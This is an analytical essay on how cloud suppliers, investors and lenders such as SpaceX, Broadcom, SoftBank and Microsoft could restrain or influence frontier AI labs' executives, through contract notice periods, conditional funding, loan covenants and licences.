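SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are much easier to end than the others. Under the original deal, which SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). According to SpaceX's final prospectus in June, neither could give notice in the first three months. The companies then enlarged the deal several times. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should be this December.

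The fixed periods in the amended agreements end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, interprets the agreements to mean that neither company can give notice before then. If so, SpaceX could take back the first block of capacity in early April at the earliest and the second at the end of May. The filings give the months but not the days, so the earliest dates would be 1 May and 29 June if each period runs to the end of its month. If the contracts let notice run during the fixed periods, SpaceX could take back the first block as early as January. The filings also do not say how the capacity is divided between the two agreements.

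Anthropic has not published the share of its computing power that comes from SpaceX, but its spending allows an estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity from a supplier it did not name. SpaceX received $5.03 billion that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If both figures are for the same machines, SpaceX accounted for about 51% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending.

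SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power must be smaller than its share of the spending, because Anthropic says short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. If it cost one and a half times as much, SpaceX's share would be about 41%, and if twice as much, 34%. By spring 2027 SpaceX would be charging about $9.3 billion a quarter. Cape Fear Advisors estimated Anthropic's payments under its longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $11.5 billion a quarter. Under the same two price assumptions, SpaceX would then supply between 29% and 35% of Anthropic's computing power. Losing roughly a third would force Anthropic to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, but it would not close the company.

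Musk has suggested that he might also use this power for non-commercial reasons. When the companies announced the deal in May, he wrote that senior people at Anthropic had impressed him when he spent time with them, but that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives the price, length and notice period but does not mention harm. Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called the statement a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

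From January, SpaceX will be able to give notice without a reason, so the condition will hardly matter. It told US securities regulators in June that either company could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". A right to reclaim the machines immediately would go further, but nobody has produced a contract that includes one.

Musk's later remarks were more about scarce compute than about harm. In late May he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short lease, that it would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, and that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very tight (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes the post). Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported that in July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting from mid-2027, he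 replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

A supplier like Musk has some advantages as a check on Anthropic's leaders. He does not depend on the founders' goodwill, he can decide quickly, and he has said publicly that a lab could lose its compute because of its conduct. Amazon's and Google's lawyers probably wouldn't let their chief executives write that.

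But SpaceX also trains Grok, a competitor to Claude. Suppose that in April 2027 Musk sees good evidence that someone at Anthropic is using an unreleased model to spy on officials. He can send 90 days' notice. He could also send it without such evidence, because Grok had fallen behind and his engineers wanted more chips, and still tell the public it was about spying. Meanwhile, Anthropic's executives have reason to avoid annoying him on matters unrelated to safety. His right to send notice gives a rival executive influence over Anthropic but does little to stop a bid for dominance, since 90 days is plenty of time for the person making it to finish or find other machines.

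SpaceX needs the rent, which limits how freely Musk can use that influence. Rentals to Anthropic and Google now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). SpaceX also had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Bloomberg reported that mismatched chips and delays in the site's connections to SpaceX's other data centres had made it hard to use for Grok (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Taking the machines back would therefore not help SpaceX much unless it could rent them to someone else.

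### Who can replace whom

In a dispute between a lab and a cloud company, the side with the better alternative to working together (its "outside option") has more power. Which side that is depends largely on how long the lab would need to find other chips and how long the cloud company would need to find another customer.

If a compute contract worth $3.1 billion a month ended, the supply of chips would affect whether the lab or the supplier lost more. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, so at that average, $3.1 billion of compute corresponds to about $5.3 billion of revenue. If the lab needed six months to replace the capacity, it would lose $32 billion of revenue and save $18.6 billion of rent, leaving it about $13 billion worse off. If chips were scarce and the supplier found a new tenant in a month, the supplier would lose $3.1 billion.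 In a glut, the supplier could lose more than the lab. A lab that replaced the capacity in a month would lose about $2.2 billion after saving the rent, while a supplier whose machines sat idle for six months would lose $18.6 billion. The example assumes that all compute earns revenue immediately, although much of it goes into training future models.

Chips were scarce in 2026, so suppliers had the advantage, and SpaceX used it to get a short lease. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily move Anthropic's capacity to other customers. The advantage may not last through 2027, because SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and Musk hopes to add about 10 gigawatts next year. SpaceX would need to find users for all of the new capacity.

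A lab improves its position by spreading its work over several suppliers, but differences between their chips make this hard. Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors each need their own low-level software, so engineers have to rewrite and tune the code for each type and check that the model still behaves the same. Anthropic has already done much of this work. It told investors that it had spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

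That software can only send work to machines that are free. It also helps more with answering customers' requests, which engineers can divide among many sites, than with training a frontier model, which ties up closely connected chips for months. In 2026, Anthropic described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. Amazon could therefore do more damage to Anthropic's next model than Amazon's share of total capacity suggests, although finished models would still run on other suppliers' machines.

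In the longer term, Anthropic wants to replace its costly short-term compute through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the chips for $125.2 billion over five years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would end the SpaceX contracts first. However, nearly all the payments that are still conditional or terminable fall after September 2027, months after SpaceX could withdraw. Anthropic will probably be most vulnerable to SpaceX between April and the autumn.

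Companies that depend on a lab for their survival are unlikely to challenge its chief executive. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale, a young data centre company, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Anthropic's commitments equal 39% of revenue for Broadcom and the internet company Akamai, but only 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Oracle, which has about $300 billion of business from OpenAI's data centre project. If spread over five years, that is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year. OpenAI could make such deals because Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host it.

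Both labs have good commercial reasons to leave suppliers that compete with them. The public may benefit too, since a lab that Google could shut down at will would be a weak competitor to Google. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the suppliers best able to refuse a lab executive. As the labs move work to companies that need them more, they reduce the risk of sabotage by a rival but lose some of the few outsiders who might be able to refuse them.

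### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

A government could decide when suppliers must act, so that they do not have to rely on their own judgment. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, somewhat as governments use banks to detect money laundering. They described four jobs:

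1. Protecting the models and data on their machines from theft and sabotage.
2. Keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, which regulators could consult.
3. Checking customers' identities and whether what they say they are doing fits how they use the chips.
4. Enforcing rules by refusing or withdrawing service when a customer breaks them.

The proposal relies on a provider being able to learn something about a customer's computing without reading the customer's code or data. The provider already knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can measure power use and traffic between machines. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, which looks different from the uneven demand of a chatbot's users. Under the proposal, a provider that saw an undeclared training run could report it, and the regulator would decide what to do.

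This would help with developers who hide a large project, but it would be less useful against a lab executive's own bid for dominance. OpenAI and Anthropic openly train enormous models, so a regulator would learn nothing new from a report that they are doing so. The misuse of a finished model would look to the provider like any other internal deployment. Confidentiality is also a problem, because the companies that would gather this information about the labs sell competing models. A lab could split its work among several providers so that none sees the whole, and a lab that owned its data centres would escape the rules unless they covered owners too. Heim and colleagues themselves discussed the problems of privacy, technical verification and customers who move abroad.

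The scheme would also make the state more powerful. A government that can order three cloud companies to disconnect a lab could use that power to restrain a chief executive who breaks the law, but also to punish a law-abiding one who has offended a minister. Courts and published criteria would reduce that danger but cause some delay.

Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could aid cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions. That May the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let certain foreign customers train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass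 destruction. These measures concern foreign customers, so they would not affect an American executive at an American lab.

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted the next year, puts its safety and reporting duties on AI developers and leaves out the shutdown requirement. The European Union's AI Act also requires the developer, rather than the cloud company, to notify the authorities about the largest models.

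Suppliers can still inform on a lab without any such law. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), tests by Amazon researchers led the US government to act against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026. The researchers had examined the model after its release, as any capable customer could have done, so the episode is little evidence of what Amazon can learn from hosting Anthropic's unreleased models.

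### Terms that would make a contract a check

A cloud company is poorly placed to judge the executives of a lab it competes with. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee are better placed to do so, but the cloud company controls the machines. A compute contract could connect the two by letting the supplier suspend service for misuse of power, but only when a named outside body asks it to. That body might be a court, an arbitrator chosen in advance or, at Anthropic, a majority of the trustees. Neither the supplier's chief executive nor the lab's could start or block the process alone.

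The contract would need to describe the misuse narrowly. Listing specific acts would be clearer than a phrase like "harm to humanity", which could cover almost anything. The list could include using a model to break into computer systems without permission, to threaten or spy on directors, trustees or officials, or to conceal an unreleased model's abilities from the board. The supplier would also need protection from damages if it followed a request in good faith, since its lawyers would otherwise advise it to wait.

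The suspension should apply to internal use of unreleased models and leave customers' service running. Disconnecting a hospital's or a bank's software to stop one executive would cause great harm, which would make a supplier hesitate to suspend service. The lab would have to keep its internal work on separate machines that the supplier could identify. The suspension might take effect within six hours and end after two weeks unless an arbitrator extended it.

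To keep a rival from profiting, the contract could forbid the supplier from using the suspended chips for its own models, and could require that the rent go into an account that neither side controls until the arbitrator rules. SpaceX would then gain nothing for Grok by accusing Anthropic. Other suppliers' contracts would need matching terms, or the lab could immediately move the suspended work to them. If competing cloud companies arranged this among themselves, they might be accused of an illegal boycott, so they would probably need a law or a regulator's approval first.

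In the earlier example of a chief executive who threatens directors before a Friday vote, the engineer could now go to the trustees on Wednesday. If a majority of them believed the engineer that evening, the supplier would have to freeze the internal machines by early Thursday, without waiting for its lawyers to settle what counts as a breach. The directors could then meet on Friday without receiving new threats. If the engineer was wrong, Anthropic would have lost some days of research, including safety research, but its customers would have noticed nothing.

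The terms would fail if the trustees sided with the executive, if nobody alerted the trustees, or if the executive had copied the model to machines outside the agreement. It is also unclear who would press for such terms. A cloud company gains little from a duty to police its largest customers, and an executive planning to misuse a model would be very unlikely to volunteer for the terms. Honest founders might accept them to reassure employees and the public. Asking for them would be easier now, while labs are short of chips, than after the labs have built enough capacity of their own.

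## Conditional funding and debt

Cloud companies and chip makers have promised the labs money as well as computing capacity, often paying only part of the money upfront. The rest may come in tranches as the lab meets agreed conditions, or as a loan. Both arrangements could give a backer some power over a lab's leaders, which its non-voting shares do not.

### Before and after the payment

A backer might promise a lab $20 billion, pay $5 billion on signing, and owe another $5 billion each time the lab's yearly revenue passes a new target. If the lab misses the first target, the backer can keep the remaining $15 billion or offer to pay anyway in return for concessions, such as cheaper access to the lab's models or a promise to keep an independent safety committee. The chief executive has to take the offer seriously unless another investor will replace the money.

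After making its last payment, a backer can still complain, sue or sell its shares, but it can no longer withhold money from the lab. An executive who expects a dispute with a backer therefore has reason to collect all the money first.

A backer's power before payment also depends on how the conditions are worded. If the condition is a revenue target and the lab meets it, the backer normally has to pay, even if it no longer trusts the chief executive. A backer has the most freedom to refuse when it has signed nothing binding.

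A lender keeps some power over a lab after the lab has spent the money. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are promises about the borrower's conduct or finances. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand early repayment. Lenders commonly include a covenant against a change in control of the borrower, and they could write one against misusing an AI model. Such a covenant would restrain the lab only while the lab could not easily repay the loan.

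### What the known conditions reward

The table covers the main conditional promises to OpenAI and Anthropic that have become public.

| Backer and lab | Conditional amount | Condition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, OpenAI (2025) | $20 billion of $40 billion | OpenAI changes how it divides profits, by the end of 2025 | Corporate restructuring |
| Nvidia, OpenAI (2025 plan, since dropped) | Up to $100 billion | OpenAI deploys Nvidia systems, one gigawatt at a time | Using more Nvidia chips |
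| Amazon, OpenAI (2026) | $35 billion of $50 billion | OpenAI lists its shares, or an undisclosed event occurs | Going public, and possibly more capable AI |
| Google, Anthropic (2026) | $20 billion, of which $10 billion remains | Revenue targets and conditions in certain compute agreements | Sales growth and more compute |
| Amazon, Anthropic (2026) | $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Capacity milestones in the two companies' commercial agreements | More compute |
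| AMD, Anthropic (2026) | $5 billion, of which $2.5 billion remains | Delivery and deployment of AMD chips | Using more AMD chips |
| Broadcom, Anthropic (2026) | $42 billion of notes | Anthropic owes rent on equipment leased from Broadcom | Leasing Broadcom's equipment |

Under the conditions that companies have disclosed, a lab gets money for growing, buying hardware or becoming more attractive to investors. None of these conditions concerns safety or an executive's abuse of power. Undisclosed ones might, since Anthropic redacted large parts of the agreements it published, and financing contracts often include a general promise to obey the law.

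Nvidia's plan for OpenAI shows that a backer can announce an investment without being bound to make it. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of its systems (NVIDIA, 2025). The first $10 billion was due on signing, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*. In December, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia later replaced the plan with a $30 billion share purchase. It could do so without breaking a contract, so it had more freedom than it would have had under any of the binding agreements in the table.

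Amazon's agreement with OpenAI is binding, but one of its conditions is secret. Amazon said in February 2026 that it would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". During the negotiations, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the $35 billion depended on a stock market listing or on a milestone for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Filings examined by GeekWire confirm that a listing would oblige Amazon to pay. The other trigger is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to buy its remaining shares, but the definition of that event is blacked out. Amazon may also choose to pay earlier.

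If the secret event is such a milestone, OpenAI would receive the $35 billion just as its models became most useful to an executive seeking power. Amazon would have a week to pay, and no right to withhold the money while somebody checked how OpenAI was using the new model.

Google has more discretion under its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic can request money until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets for the preceding twelve months and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Zinner notes that Google can defer payments tied to the revenue targets, and that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets. The prospectus described $20 billion of such funding, although Rijo reads the exhibits as letting Google tie $30 billion to revenue.

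Google has since given up much of that leverage. Its purchase of about $10 billion of stock alongside Anthropic's listing counted toward the money it had promised to provide later, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase worked the same way. As Zinner explains, Anthropic received $12.5 billion in cash that it would otherwise have had to meet conditions to get. Both companies apparently paid early because they wanted the shares, and nothing suggests that they got any say over Anthropic's conduct in return.

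Amazon's $15 billion for Anthropic depends on capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. When Anthropic draws the money, Amazon receives shares up to its ownership cap, and anything above the cap remains an interest-free loan. Amazon can waive the cap, which is another possible reason it owned 14.6% after the listing. It can also recover some of its older loans without suing, by paying Anthropic less under other contracts, but only when the loans fall due.

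Backers could make funding conditional on safety. Banks already make sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rate rises slightly if the borrower misses environmental or social targets. Misuse of a model is hard to define and detect, but each payment could depend on something easier to check, such as whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects four of Anthropic's directors or whether OpenAI's safety committee can still halt a release. Either condition would discourage executives from dismantling internal checks between payments. Public documents contain no such conditions, and the one known condition on a lab's structure worked against such checks.

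### SoftBank and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI used to cap what its investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI was to receive everything above the caps, so if AI became as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, most of the wealth would go to the nonprofit.

SoftBank made a large part of its funding depend on changing this. On 31 March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, some of which it planned to pass on to other investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the terms:

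1. In April, OpenAI would receive $10 billion whatever happened.
2. In December, it would receive up to $30 billion more if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in certain circumstances by early 2026.
3. If it had not, the December payment would fall to $10 billion.

Missing the deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, more than its 2025 revenue. SoftBank's claim on profits would become preferred shares after the restructuring, and ordinary shares when OpenAI went public.

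In October, SoftBank's board approved the final payment on the same condition, according to a press report relayed by Reuters (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October. This removed the profit caps, and the nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above them for about a quarter of the shares. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11% (SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025)).

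This is the clearest known case of a backer's money changing how a frontier lab is governed. The money pushed OpenAI to become more like an ordinary company, with unlimited returns for investors and shares it could sell to the public, but it did nothing to limit Sam Altman's power as chief executive.

SoftBank's influence on the restructuring is less certain. OpenAI's management had wanted to restructure since at least 2024, because the caps made it harder to raise money. Investors in its October 2024 funding round could reportedly reclaim their money if the company failed to restructure within two years. SoftBank may therefore have asked for something Altman already wanted. But the deadline would still have helped him persuade anyone inside OpenAI who objected, because he could tell them that delay would cost $20 billion.

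The condition also left an important check in place. SoftBank's published condition mentioned the division of profits, where the old structure limited SoftBank's own return, but not control of the company. OpenAI could therefore satisfy it while the nonprofit kept its right to appoint the directors, which could still restrain an executive. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so public officials rather than the investor protected this check.

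SoftBank has not repeated the demand. In February 2026 it promised OpenAI another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). It scheduled three payments of $10 billion for April, July and October, and borrowed the money for the first (SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026)). Payments tied only to dates help an investor arrange its own borrowing but give it almost no power over the lab.

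### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic looks more threatening because it combines a lease with a loan. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to repay) in place of part of the rent on Anthropic's $125.2 billion chip lease. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, calculates that the notes could cover about a third of the lease. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, so an executive could not spend the loan on anything else.

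The notes carry 9% interest a year in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Each quarter Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. After five years, a $10 billion note would grow to about $15.6 billion if issued in normal conditions (10 × 1.0225²⁰) and about $19.0 billion if issued during a breach period. These sums are illustrations, since the notes might fall due sooner or Broadcom might convert them into shares.

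The extra four percentage points would not stop a determined executive. Even if Anthropic issued all $42 billion during a breach period, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion to its interest in the first year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Rijo.

A default would hurt Anthropic much more. The company warned investors that certain failures to pay or perform could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and restrict its use of the notes to cover them. It has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. If Anthropic defaulted when it was short of money, Broadcom could demand tens of billions of dollars and would be in a strong position to ask for a new chief executive.

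But lenders write these clauses to protect their money. If an Anthropic executive used an unreleased model to spy on officials while the company kept paying Broadcom its rent on time, the known terms would give Broadcom no reason to act. Broadcom would also have a commercial reason to stay quiet, because it expects Anthropic to become its largest compute customer in 2027.

Other lenders may give even less attention to who runs Anthropic. In October a group led by Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to support the chips' value up to the amount of the senior debt, the part repaid first (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)). A bank with that protection has less need to monitor Anthropic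 closely.

Lenders without a guarantee were more demanding. Semafor reported that Anthropic resisted giving detailed financial information to lenders considering $4.6 billion of notes that Broadcom did not guarantee, and that some of them declined to take part. Their refusal did not make Anthropic give them the information.

### How long Anthropic can do without new money

Withholding money matters only if the lab needs it. Set against the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales would last about 20 months:

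117 ÷ 70.7 × 12 ≈ 19.9

This leaves out Anthropic's revenue and the $131 billion it already had. Including the earlier cash, it could pay for about 42 months.

The bills will probably grow, however, since most of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments fall due later. If everything due after the first year were spread evenly over the next nine, payments would be about $92 billion a year, and the $117 billion would last 18 months instead of 20. The actual payments are probably larger in the early years. But revenue makes the money last longer, and this effect matters more. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, so its customers were already paying for nearly all of its running costs, including compute.

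Google, Amazon and AMD together have at most $27.5 billion in conditional funding left to provide, less than a quarter of what Anthropic kept from the listing. If all three refused to pay because they distrusted Dario Amodei, Anthropic would have to plan more carefully but could carry on. Broadcom's $42 billion is larger, but Anthropic could pay the rent in cash instead.

The listing thus weakened the backers' leverage, which had been considerable a year or two earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly double what it earned in the first half of 2025, according to Zinner. It could not have continued long without investors. Amazon or Google could then have demanded a safety condition with little risk of losing the deal to a rival, though competition authorities might have objected if either had demanded too much influence. By late 2026, the backers' best chance to put conditions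 on Anthropic's funding had probably passed, though another could come if its growth stalls.

### OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026

OpenAI was in a weaker position. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had raised only $11 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Kommersant in *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026). AI stocks were falling, and some investors reduced their commitments. The round was still open in early December.

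Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion. At that rate, the $20 billion target would cover about four and a half months of losses. The $122 billion OpenAI had raised earlier in the year would cover 27 months, or 19 without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, but OpenAI has already spent some of that money. These figures are rough because operating losses include non-cash costs, such as employees' shares, and leave out much of the spending on equipment.

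OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, which could make the shortage worse. If Amazon has not yet paid its $35 billion, OpenAI may have to wait longer for it, unless the secret event happens first. OpenAI also lacks an official credit rating, which makes it hard to borrow cheaply.

This was a good moment for investors to ask for changes in how OpenAI is run, but their reported complaints were about its finances. Kitson mentions doubts about the valuation, irritation that OpenAI had presented the lower price as a benefit, and criticism of its non-binding spending commitments and ambiguous annualised figures. Investors won a valuation about 11% lower. They may have privately raised concerns about safety or Altman's authority, but there are no reports that they did.

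No single investor had much power, because the whole $20 billion round would buy only about 1.6% of OpenAI at the new valuation. A venture firm that demanded a stronger safety committee could expect OpenAI to go to another firm instead. OpenAI also approached wealthy individuals and their family offices, with little success at first. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to become the largest backers of the round, and that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. A lab may turn to backers with stronger aims of their own when familiar investors hesitate.

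### Whether scarcity makes executives careful

A shortage of money could make a chief executive more cautious. Investors ask harder questions when they have less to spend, as they did about OpenAI's figures, and a scandal during a funding round could end it. A lab with less cash also buys fewer chips and can start fewer risky projects. The economist Michael Jensen argued more generally in 1986 that managers with plenty of spare cash tend to waste it on expansion, and that debt disciplines them because they must keep earning enough to repay it.

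The opposite argument is that people with little left to lose take bigger risks. If a lab will fail without a breakthrough, its shareholders lose about the same whether it fails safely or disastrously, but they gain a great deal if a gamble succeeds. Its executives might shorten safety tests to release a product sooner, or let an insufficiently tested model train its successor. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, and delaying a release would be hard while it is asking investors to believe that forecast.

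Studies of other industries give some support to both arguments. Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that US companies with poor credit ratings and underfunded pension plans put more of their pension money into safe assets instead of gambling with it. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if the airline was small. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that workers' injury rates rose as a company's debt increased and after its cash flow fell.

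These findings are compatible. Companies short of money seem to avoid obvious financial gambles but spend less on preventing harm, perhaps because the savings are immediate and the accidents are uncertain. Frontier labs would probably behave similarly, though they face far fewer regulations than airlines on how they must test their products. A lab under financial pressure is therefore more likely to skimp on safety than to become more careful about it.

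An executive may want dominance whether the lab is rich or poor. A rich lab can ignore its backers. When money is short, an executive who expects to lose the company has less reason to wait and might see misusing a powerful model as a way to keep it. Backers have their best chance to set conditions when a lab needs money, but they would have to do so before the executive became desperate. OpenAI's investors appear to have used that chance to get a lower price instead.

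## Licences, information rights and what backers can see

SoftBank spent billions on shares in OpenAI, but Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models. The licence runs until 2032, so Microsoft might be able to keep using the models after a break with OpenAI's leaders. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI have given it information that most investors lack. The licence and the information could help Microsoft restrain an executive if it noticed misconduct in time.

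### The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI said that it needed a lot of money for computing power but that building a product "would mean changing our focus", so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner. Under the contract, a system would count as AGI, or artificial general intelligence, if it was highly autonomous and did better than people at "most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item about the exhibits in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman.

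Exclusive supply made OpenAI hard to separate from Microsoft. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study, found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the deal. By then Microsoft had built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. ChatGPT users later sued Microsoft, alleging that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing the company to use a single cloud. A California judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported.

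The two companies have renegotiated several times. The table gives the main terms, most of which they announced themselves.

| Date | Cloud supply | Microsoft's licence | Effect of reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Technology that falls short of AGI | Microsoft has no rights to AGI; OpenAI's board decides when AGI exists |
| 2023 | Microsoft remains exclusive | As before | AGI reportedly requires systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit |
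| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | As before | As before |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI promises to buy $250 billion more of its services | Models and products until 2032, including any after AGI | An expert panel must confirm AGI, which would end Microsoft's exclusivity and its rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but its products normally reach Microsoft's first | Models and products until 2032, no longer exclusive | None announced |

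The October 2025 agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, as OpenAI (2025) announced. Microsoft's earlier contract had reportedly barred it from doing so until 2030.

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, which planned to buy large amounts of capacity on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). On 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive said OpenAI's models would reach Amazon's customers within weeks.

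### A clause meant to restrain the investor

OpenAI's original licence to Microsoft excluded AGI. According to OpenAI's description of its own structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board decides when it has attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and commercial terms do not cover such a system. The exclusion was meant to prevent a company like Microsoft from misusing a machine as capable as the human brain. It allowed OpenAI to accept a corporation's money while keeping its most powerful technology under a nonprofit board.

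The clause made sense if the board was more trustworthy than the investor, but it could also have helped an ambitious chief executive. An executive who had filled the board with allies could have asked it to declare AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to the models that made the executive dangerous.

The clause was also useful in bargaining because the definition of AGI was so vague. By 2024 OpenAI's executives reportedly saw it as a way to get a better contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, relays a report that the 2023 agreement recognised AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. That test would have made an early declaration harder.

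Microsoft wanted to get rid of the clause. It withheld its approval of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 to achieve this, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Under a compromise that October, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The companies did not disclose the panel's members or criteria, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but had no announced role in checking how OpenAI used its models.

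The April 2026 amendment seems to have ended the AGI clause. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and Directions on Microsoft concluded from this wording that the clause was gone, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) also linked the wording to the clause's end. However, the companies did not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, so some provisions that depend on AGI may survive in the unpublished contract.

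### How a licence can check an executive

A backer can break with a lab more easily if it can continue without that lab. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, and without a licence it would risk losing access to the models in any serious dispute. In November 2023, during the dispute over Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

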